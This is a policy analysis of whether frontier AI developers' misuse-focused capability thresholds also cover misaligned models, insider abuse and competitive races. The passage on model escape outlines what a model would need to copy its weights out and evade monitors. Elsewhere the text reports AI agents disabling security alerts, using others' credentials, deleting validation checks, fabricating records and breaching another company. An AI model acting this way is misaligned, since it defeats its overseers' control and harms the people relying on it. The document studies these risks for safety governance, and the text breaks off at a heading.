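# Whether misuse-focused capability thresholds also reduce misalignment and structural AI risk

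## The claim, the reply and the questions that decide between them

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which its developer, or a law, requires further protections. Thresholds are central to most frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI developers explain which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research.

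The thresholds for weapons and cyberattack mostly describe help that a model could give someone with bad intentions. But a model might also cause harm on its own, the company that built it might abuse it, or competition between companies might do damage that nobody intends. People disagree about how much thresholds written with human attackers in mind protect against those dangers.

### One cyber threshold, four kinds of harm

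Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes a cyber threshold that a model crosses when it could raise a moderately resourced state's hacking operations to the level of the top intelligence services. (He wrote the paper at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI developer.) To test for this, a developer would give the model to people with the skills of that state's hackers and ask them to attempt very difficult break-ins at organisations that had agreed to take part. If they succeeded, the developer would need safeguards that make it very hard for users to draw the ability out of the model and for thieves to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer would wait until those safeguards were ready.

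Suppose a model has crossed that line. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model, as when the state's hackers open an account under a false name and use the model to shut down power and water plants.

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend or authorise. For example, a model that a company has set to work on its research code might copy its own weights to an outside server. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists this danger and the sabotage of further AI research. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system.

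A developer-directed threat is harm that an AI company or its insiders cause by using the company's model for their own ends. For example, a few employees could use an unreleased model to attack a competitor's network while nobody outside the company knows the model exists.

Structural risk is harm from how AI changes incentives, competition and the distribution of power, and it can arise without a malicious user or a faulty model. For example, two companies might each believe that the other is about to release a model with this hacking ability, and each might cut its testing from two months to two weeks to avoid coming second. Both models would then be released before hospitals had patched their software.

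### The claim

A model that tried to escape its developer would need many of the same skills that would make it useful to a criminal, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and avoiding detection. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases its proposal on this overlap, with a single list of nine dangerous capabilities that covers both misuse and misalignment. Its entry on "self-proliferation" describes a model that breaks out through a vulnerability, earns money from ransomware and rents computers to run further AI systems. Most of what it describes after the escape is ordinary cybercrime.

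Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". Under that rule, nobody has to determine who or what would cause the harm before taking precautions.

Capability is also what testers know how to measure. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests, which check whether a model is disposed to do harm, to be the hardest to build, because good behaviour in a test does not show what a model would do with a real opportunity. In the discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay defending the earliest frameworks, its author also said that developers could already run concrete tests of capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by studying other industries. It argues that limits on risk itself would be more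 principled, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable, so for now companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds. Capability serves as a proxy for risk, measured in its place because the two tend to move together.

Shevlane and colleagues note that a human attacker can supply whatever the model lacks. A model should therefore become useful to a hacker some time before it could run a whole operation alone, and a threshold set for the hacker would trip first, giving early warning of the danger from a model acting alone. Karnofsky explicitly reasons this way, leaving some capabilities off his list because another tripwire (his word for a threshold) looks like a good proxy or early sign of them. His persuasion tripwire concerns the cost of changing people's votes or views, and he also treats it as a warning that a rogue model might one day talk a company's employees into lifting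 its safeguards.

The strongest version of the claim is that a misaligned model needs many of the abilities that a dangerous user needs, that testers can measure those abilities today, and that a threshold on them slows their growth or brings scrutiny before either threat matures. Its defenders can add that a pause would also reduce some structural risk by giving rivals, regulators and the public time to adjust.

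The claim relies on two premises that *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies behind many arguments from testing. The first is that a model that does not show an ability in tests probably cannot do harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous ability before it arrives. Misalignment weakens the first premise in a way that misuse does not, because a misaligned model might underperform on purpose, while a hacker cannot make a model look weak in the developer's laboratory.

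### The frameworks of 2023

Companies wrote the idea into policy within months. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published in September 2023 when METR was called ARC Evals, explained what people now call if-then commitments: if a model has a given dangerous ability, the developer must have given protections in place or stop scaling up. The primer worked through two examples, help with bioweapons and "autonomous replication and adaptation", which is a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. For the second, METR asked for security that would keep the weights from being taken by malicious actors "or potentially even by the model itself".

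Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's promise to pause scaling or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. In the announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals in particular for help with evaluations of autonomous capabilities. OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework late that year. Both companies have since revised their 2023 texts.

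Concern about models acting alone was there from the start, so it is a little unfair to call the whole approach a defence against misuse. The emphasis did shift towards misuse, however. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, says that the frameworks concentrate more on misuse than risk management in other sectors does. It also describes autonomous behaviour as a field without established methods of assessment.

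### The reply

Someone who accepts everything about shared abilities can still object to what happens after a model crosses a threshold. At the cyber threshold, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, secures its weights, and adds classifiers, which are separate automated systems that inspect the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. METR's survey defines the frameworks' deployment measures as those that prevent "unauthorized use of a model's dangerous capabilities". The unauthorised user in this picture is an outsider, whereas the model and the people who own it are already inside the developer's defences.

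METR argued this point in its essay on models before release. A powerful model can do damage before it is released, whereas toys and cars mostly put the buyer at risk, so testing them just before sale makes sense. METR wrote that pre-deployment testing "does nothing" to catch a model that misbehaves in training or internal use, and that it does nothing to prevent misuse by staff if they start using the model before the test.

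Refusal training is especially weak against the developer. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that anyone with access to the weights can undo it. The paper makes this point about poor security and published weights, but it also applies to the developer, who always has the weights.

The two problems may even pull against each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a model that does what people ask is also more useful to bad people. They think that approaches without this cost are possible in principle. Their argument runs from alignment to misuse and does not show that safeguards against misuse make misalignment worse, but it does count against assuming that progress on one front carries over to the other.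 Google DeepMind kept the two apart in its own planning: in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) the company's safety framework carries the strategy against misuse, while the strategy against misalignment begins with good oversight of the model. (The framework is not confined to misuse, though: version 3.0, as METR's survey records, has thresholds for misalignment alongside those for misuse.)

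The objection is simpler for structural risk. Shevlane and colleagues left this risk out of their proposal because it depends so much on factors outside the model, which tests of a model reveal less about. The 2023 primer raised the worse possibility that thresholds slow cautious developers while incautious ones go as fast as they can.

METR concedes that testing before release can prevent many harms from outsiders, and calls it likely necessary. But it wanted testing to happen earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, with better monitoring and security inside the company. The reply is therefore limited to where and when the thresholds apply, and a developer could address much of it without giving up thresholds.

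### Two routes to indirect protection

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "protection", which covers two mechanisms that have little to do with each other.

A threshold can delay development or bring scrutiny to it. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to respond to worrying results by postponing a planned training run or pausing a current one while they studied why the ability had emerged, changed the training method or settled for a smaller model. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* extends this across the industry. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers learn of it and pause as well. Such a delay helps no matter whom the safeguards are designed to stop, because a hacker, a misaligned model or a scheming executive cannot use an ability that does not yet exist. But the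 threshold has to delay development itself, which does not happen if a company responds by adding a classifier and releasing on schedule. A late pause also leaves some risk because, as METR observes, trained weights can still be stolen after all further work has stopped.

Alternatively, safeguards meant for one threat may also work on another. Security around the weights is the best candidate, because a barrier that stops a thief from taking the weights may also stop the model from sending them out. Shevlane and colleagues named insiders, outsiders and the model itself as threats that security must consider. Some of their measures clearly address threats from inside, namely isolated machines, monitoring of the model's behaviour, and a rule that two people must approve any change to the systems that run it. The two-person rule would hinder a lone rogue employee but would do much less against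 leaders acting together.

It is uncertain how long such safeguards will hold, and for a cyber threshold, the capability that triggers them can also weaken them. Access controls and monitoring can support a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), such a case becomes substantially harder to maintain once models exceed human ability in software engineering and cybersecurity, because they may find vulnerabilities in the systems that contain them.

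### What a judge has to ask

For any particular threshold, and for each threat other than misuse, the dispute comes down to these questions.

1. What does the threshold measure, and what does it require? "Cyber capability" could mean helping a novice write malware or running an entire intrusion without help. The required response could be a filter on customer accounts or a halt to training.

2. Does the other threat need that ability? A model that breaks out of a well-guarded network needs serious hacking skill. A model that slips quiet errors into its developer's safety research may need none, since it already has the access that an outside attacker would have to win. That possibility cuts against the comfortable assumption that a misuse threshold always trips first. The proxy could still work if the abilities merely tend to arrive together, but then someone has to show that they do.

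3. Does crossing the threshold change development? The evidence to look for is a training run that a company postponed, shrank or opened to outside inspection. A later release date alone can leave the model at work inside the company for all the extra weeks.

4. Do the safeguards reach the place where the threat arises? Classifiers on the public service do not touch a research cluster unless the developer runs them there too.

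5. Do they work there? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about theirs. An outsider may often be unable to answer this one at all.

Delay and safeguards both fail against another threat if it neither requires the measured ability nor tends to arrive with it, because the threshold is then unrelated to the danger. Otherwise, either can help even if the other fails. A threshold has fewer ways to reduce structural risk. A classifier cannot prevent a race between companies, so a threshold can ease the race only by slowing development or making it more visible, and only if rivals do not use the pause to get ahead.

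## Reading what a threshold measures and what it requires

A threshold's title contains little information. To compare thresholds, a reader needs to find four things in the text: the ability the developer measures, the harm it wants to prevent, the protections it requires, and the stage by which those protections must be in place. That stage is usually release to customers, internal deployment (the developer's use of a model for its own work) or training.

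OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out most of this in a single table. A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this with what the novice could have done using the tools of 2021. The harm OpenAI links to this level is more frequent terrorism by non-state groups. OpenAI requires security controls while it develops the model, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company.

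This is a misuse threshold in every respect. The harm requires someone who wants the weapon, and most of the protection limits that person's access to the model. OpenAI also designs its tests around an attacker. It tries to approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model by testing a version that rarely refuses, with the best supporting software available.

### High and Critical

OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model at the High level would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

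In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. It counts as Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, against many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. A model also counts as Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

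The two levels also differ in timing. OpenAI requires safeguards on a High model before deployment, although security controls apply earlier. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. For all three Critical levels, the table requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a standard OpenAI sets itself.

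The earlier date partly answers METR's objection that a model can do damage before release. A model that can break into hardened systems unaided could do so during training if it had tools and network access. OpenAI includes attacks on its own infrastructure in its description of the Critical cyber harm.

Suppose a model has reached High in cybersecurity and thirty researchers are using it to write code. At this level OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", but it gives no number for large-scale, so thirty people may not count. If the model were Critical, the safeguards would have been required while it was still in training, regardless of the number of users.

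High cybersecurity is the only entry in the main table that explicitly calls for safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, also notes this. It considers the revision's attention to misalignment in internal deployment much better than the older text's single sentence on alignment, but finds the proposed safeguards inadequate.

OpenAI also lists "Research Categories", abilities that it studies but for which it has set no High or Critical levels. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Under this category, OpenAI suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for models that are High or Critical in any tracked area, including biology. But it lists this as a "potential response", so it is weaker than the requirements in the main table.

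The other Research Categories include a model's ability to underperform on purpose in safety tests, undermine safeguards, and survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown. All of these would help a model work against its developer. OpenAI's 2025 revision also split up Model Autonomy, a category it had previously tracked. The revision kept thresholds for self-improvement but dropped them for long-range autonomy and self-replication because OpenAI considered the threat models too immature. Misalignment therefore gained a larger role in the safeguards but a smaller one in what OpenAI measures against fixed thresholds.

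### OpenAI's two pathways

The definition of Critical cyber ability doesn't specify who directs the attack. The phrase "high level desired goal" suggests that a person supplies the goal, but a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided has the same ability whoever sets the goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its Astra model. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) firmly designated the model at this level and explicitly interpreted the threshold as covering two pathways to severe harm: malicious people might use Astra to attack hardened systems, or Astra might take unauthorised, misaligned actions with no malicious user involved. OpenAI wrote that the second danger applies to internal development as well as to release. To address it, the company required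 a very high standard of alignment and, as a second layer, systems that quickly detect and contain harmful actions.

OpenAI had adopted this reading before what it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. In April 2025, it wrote that its approach to Critical abilities would have to withstand both malicious actors, inside or outside the company, and misaligned models. The 2025 table left the Critical safeguards for OpenAI to specify later, and the September post, published weeks after the incident, added detail.

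An appendix to the 2025 framework illustrates what protection against a misaligned model means at the High level. OpenAI can argue that the model cannot carry out the harm autonomously, that its values hold up in unfamiliar situations, that it follows instructions that rule out the harm, that overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the access it would need. One argument may be enough if it covers every plausible route to the harm. OpenAI could hardly use the first argument for a model at the Critical cyber level, since a model qualifies for that level partly by working without human help.

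OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026 it promised changes, which the press described as a rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said it was already rewriting the document, as did Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) in The Next Web. OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was vaguer. It promised to "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and it gave no date.

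In September OpenAI was still applying the 2025 definition of Critical. None of the nine posts on its *Safety* news page dated from 7 October to 9 November 2026 includes a new version. The text of 15 April 2025 therefore seems to have still been in force in early November.

### Loss of control as a category

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. It covers four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

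The loss-of-control tiers describe abilities that a model could use against its overseers even without a malicious user. At Tier 1, a model can deceive in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to do so. At Tier 2, it works at about the level of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's examples include planting software vulnerabilities that survive expert review. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

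The text gives much less detail about what should happen once a model reaches one of these tiers. OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except those for self-improvement, and attaches no particular safeguard to any of them. Under its general rule, the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable until it has taken further measures. The assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They apply to internally deployed models only "in some cases", where the risk is that the model will get around oversight.

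Tier 3 for cyber offence repeats the Critical cyber definition almost word for word but leaves out the instruction to halt development. OpenAI continues to apply both frameworks, so the halt remains company policy, but someone who read only the legal document would not learn of it.

| Threshold | Ability measured | Harm named | Protections due | Protections required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Helping a novice create a known threat | More terrorism by non-state groups | Security in development; the rest before external release | Security controls; safeguards against misuse |
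| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the search for usable flaws | More and larger attacks; a model that bypasses OpenAI's own controls | Security in development; the rest before external release or large-scale internal deployment | Security controls; safeguards against misuse and, for internal use, misalignment |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or running a novel attack from a broad goal | Catastrophe caused by a single actor; attacks on military, industrial or OpenAI systems | During development | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
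| OpenAI, loss of control, Tier 2 | Expert-level work on long tasks, with reliable evasion of monitoring | People unable to direct, modify or shut down a model | Mostly before external deployment | General risk rules; nothing specific to the tier |

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to link misalignment to its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned AI research. Once a model crossed it, the company had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

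Measurements had become too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether to examine misalignment, so Anthropic stopped waiting for the threshold to be crossed. A developer that acted only when a threshold was crossed would have had no reason to write the report.

Two weeks later Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite. It now publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. The policy still has capability thresholds. Anthropic clarified the one on AI research in version 3.1 and revised the one on new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 in May 2026.

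The risk assessment in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* begins with "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment, and that it would probably stop catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers more plausible. It considers catastrophe less likely from external use than from internal use, whereas misuse thresholds emphasise external use. The report also covers review before internal deployment and monitoring of internal use. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

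This form of protection is an argument backed by evidence, similar to a safety case, and it can address misalignment directly. But the developer is judging its own model, and readers have to decide how far to trust each step of the argument. A threshold with a fixed response leaves less room for such judgement, at least once everyone agrees that a model has crossed it.

Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance, the "frontier compliance framework." In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this weaker document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Calvin also objects to version 3's retreat from unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Together with OpenAI's legal framework, his point about internal deployment suggests that a document written for regulators may cover more kinds of harm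 but apply to fewer stages of a model's life.

Google DeepMind sorts its thresholds by the source of danger. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has misuse thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It has separate misalignment thresholds based on what DeepMind calls instrumental reasoning, which roughly means whether a model understands its own situation and can act stealthily enough to get around oversight. A model reaches the first of these when DeepMind can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control without further protections. DeepMind has described this approach as exploratory, and OpenAI later used the same word for its loss-of-control tiers. Both companies have chosen relevant abilities to measure, but neither regards its scale as settled.

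### The legal lists

The four categories in OpenAI's legal framework are the four systemic risks specified in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it mentions misalignment and deception among the possible causes. It doesn't set a level of ability at which this risk begins and leaves developers to define their own tiers, as OpenAI has tried to do with its exploratory tiers.

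California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. These figures are far below the thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The harm must also come about in one of the ways the law lists. Only one, expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, is plainly about misuse. Another is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This last provision can cover misuse as well as misalignment, since a criminal could set such a model going, but it applies even if no criminal is involved.

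SB 53 requires developers to report "loss of control" incidents that cause death or injury, but it doesn't define the phrase. Anyone applying it has to work from the passage on evading control. OpenAI's own definition combines the European and Californian wording. It covers people's inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, the model's evasion of its developer's or user's controls, and the four crimes.

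New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered severe harm through CBRN weapons, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. It did not name loss of control. Later amendments brought the act's wording closer to California's.

None of the three gives developers a ready-made capability threshold. The EU and California require developers to set and explain their own capability levels, so what the law requires in practice depends heavily on the company frameworks. A regulator may be able to object to a weak threshold, but the text doesn't provide a better one.

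### How misuse-focused the thresholds are

Of the six thresholds in OpenAI's main table, only the two for biology and chemistry define harm entirely by what people might do with the model. The two cyber thresholds cover both attacks by people and danger to OpenAI's own systems and controls. The self-improvement thresholds concern the pace of AI research and, at the Critical level, whether people can keep control.

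The protections at the High level focus much more heavily on misuse. OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users in two of its three areas, but safeguards against misalignment in only one, for internal deployment above an unspecified scale. Its tests approximate what a determined attacker could extract. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 remark that frameworks concentrate on misuse therefore still fairly describes OpenAI's High level, where a developer has concrete instructions to follow.

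"Misuse-focused" is a poor description of the Critical level, where safeguards must address misaligned models as well as malicious people and must be in place before release. The loss-of-control tiers and DeepMind's instrumental reasoning thresholds are not misuse thresholds either. The claim that thresholds ignore misalignment is therefore out of date. But the entries written with misalignment in mind are mostly newer and more tentative, with less detail about what a developer must do, so pointing to their existence is a weak defense of the frameworks.

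Both companies have proposed going further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared thresholds that start with monitorability, meaning how reliably overseers can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the same day for mandatory risk assessments before training or internal deployment.

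### What no list covers

None of these frameworks or laws has a threshold for a developer that uses a model for its own ends. OpenAI comes closest by including malicious insiders among the dangers at the Critical level. Its security controls would hinder a rogue engineer because they limit each employee's access and require several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. But the company's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews models under the framework, and they can make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions if it learns of them and is willing to act.

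In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders by excluding sophisticated insiders, and insiders working under a state's influence, from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. ASL-3 was the set of stronger protections that Anthropic's policy then required once a model reached certain thresholds. An employee with deep knowledge of the company's systems could use an unreleased model without others noticing.

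Structural risk is missing for a different reason. OpenAI tracks an ability only if capability tests can closely follow its potential for harm and that harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A race between companies fails the first condition because it is not an ability of any model. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, partly because it judged that many of the risks need society-wide solutions. California's law and OpenAI's legal framework both count deaths and losses from a single incident, but a gradual transfer of power to one company might never involve such an incident.

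Harmful manipulation is the closest item on the lists to structural risk, since it includes election interference and attempts to undermine democratic processes. But OpenAI says its method for assessing manipulation is at an early stage, and it thinks monitoring after release may address the problem better than testing beforehand.

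## Checking whether a misaligned model needs the ability being measured

Suppose an unreleased model is doing engineering work on its developer's research cluster and tries to copy its weights to an outside machine and keep running there. It has to plan over hours or days and recover when a step fails. It has to reach the weights, which probably sit behind access controls, and get them past the limits on outgoing traffic. Once outside, it needs powerful computers, so it needs money, stolen accounts or a person willing to help. It has to do all this without the company's monitors noticing. It also has to tell a real opportunity from a staged one, because a developer that catches it trying to escape in a test is unlikely to give it a real chance.

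To escape, the model must therefore be able to plan over long horizons, gain access to systems, acquire resources, avoid detection and recognise tests. Thresholds on cyberattack, biology, persuasion and AI research measure these abilities to very different degrees.

| Ability the escape needs | Cyber threshold | Biology threshold | Persuasion threshold | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
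| Long-horizon planning | Yes, if the test is a whole intrusion | A little, in planning laboratory work | A little | Yes, in long engineering projects |
| Gaining access to systems | Yes, directly | No | Through people who hand over access | No, since the model usually has access already |
| Acquiring resources | Partly, by taking over accounts and machines | No | Partly, through fraud or by recruiting helpers | No |
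| Avoiding detection | Partly, since intruders hide from defenders | No | Partly, by hiding a motive | Indirectly, through knowledge of how monitoring works |
| Recognising tests | No | No | No | Indirectly, through knowledge of how developers build tests |

Cyber misuse and model escape require many of the same skills, because escaping mostly means hacking through security from the inside. OpenAI's Critical cyber level also covers attacks that a model carries out from start to finish without help, which require planning as well as hacking. OpenAI's agents needed both when they broke into Hugging Face.

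The abilities needed to make a biological weapon overlap little with those a model needs to escape, because knowing how to grow a virus does not get a model past a firewall. That knowledge would matter later, if an escaped model tried to hurt people and found someone with a laboratory. But a model could fail every biology test and still escape. The shared abilities are general skills, such as following a long procedure and working out why a step failed.

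Persuasion falls somewhere in between. In a report on loss of control for Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more tools and permissions.

None of the four thresholds directly measures whether a model can recognise a test, and none measures whether it can hide from its own developer. Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning thresholds and OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers were attempts to fill that gap.

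### Harm that takes little skill

An escape demands more capability than some other misaligned behavior. OpenAI has described an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages covered monitoring notifications. The company's auditor agents, AI systems that search for situations in which a model misbehaves, found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing validation checks that were in the way, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

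A model far below the High cyber level can do these things if somebody has left a password within its reach or if it has permission to edit the file that contains the check. This is one reason Stix and colleagues focus on where a system is deployed, what tools it has and what it is allowed to do with them. Another reason is that researchers still poorly understand how a model's abilities and inclinations contribute to loss of control.

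Their report also grades loss of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it starts. An engineer can switch the security alerts back on in a minute, but a model must copy itself, keep its access or hide very well for its actions to survive discovery. That takes much more of the capability a cyber threshold measures. The threshold is therefore a better proxy for harm that is hard to stop than for misaligned behaviour in general. The exception is quiet sabotage of safety research, which could last for months without any hacking.

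### How closely abilities rise together

There is decent evidence that knowledge of pathogens and skill at hacking tend to appear in the same models, so crossing a biology threshold could still be a warning sign of a dangerous agent.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know whether tests sold as measures of safety really measured general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, medicine and similar subjects. They put every benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then used principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most:

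s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are one model's rescaled scores, w₁ to w₁₂ are weights that are the same for every model, and s is the model's general capability score. This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and for 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not been further trained to be chat assistants. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single sum could account for much of the variation.

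Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on s with their ranking on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. The rank correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity, where 1 would mean identical rankings. (The paper reports them as negative because it scores a model higher for knowing less.) Because the biology and cybersecurity rankings both agree so closely with the ranking on s, they must also agree to some extent with each other. Their correlation must be at least 0.5, and would be about 0.75 if general capability is all they share.

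So among those models, a biology test was a fairly good guide to cyber knowledge, even though hacking needs no biology. But WMDP tests factual knowledge and doesn't require the model to break into anything. It also rewards good guessing. Researchers who later used its biology questions found that always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%, when chance would give 25%. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests.

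Newer data show the same broad pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one capability index, using a statistical method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the data behind the index. The first principal component explains about half the variation, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights of similar size. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, was 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

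These figures probably overstate what a developer can conclude about its next model. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Its data on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A developer applying a threshold needs to know whether a model that is slightly better at biology than one released months earlier is also slightly better at hacking.

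*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) addresses that problem more directly by dividing models into periods. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, after developers began training models specifically to reason, it explained 64%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. Still, correlations would fall in this way if developers had begun to train abilities separately.

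A larger gap in this evidence is that the benchmarks don't test whether a model can hide from a monitor or notice that it is being evaluated. They mostly test mathematics, science, coding, common sense and computer use, so they can't show that those two abilities rise with the others. They probably do, since both depend on reasoning about a situation, but this is an inference.

### Why holding back one ability may not hold back the rest

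Correlations between benchmarks could be misleading about what happens when a developer deliberately restrains one ability, because they come from models whose developers were trying to improve everything at once. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better because they are older, but limiting the growth of their feet would not make them worse readers.

Epoch AI's essay describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but they rise together because customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one.

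The essay slightly favours the contingent world because of a second, weaker component in the data. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because most of the top-scoring models are versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. The essay calls this weak evidence, and the component is only borderline statistically significant.

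Whether a misaligned model needs the measured ability matters for a threshold only if the developer responds selectively. Postponing a training run delays all of the model's abilities either way, but removing only its biology abilities and continuing development doesn't delay the others. Such selective removal used to be mostly hypothetical.

### Taking the biology out

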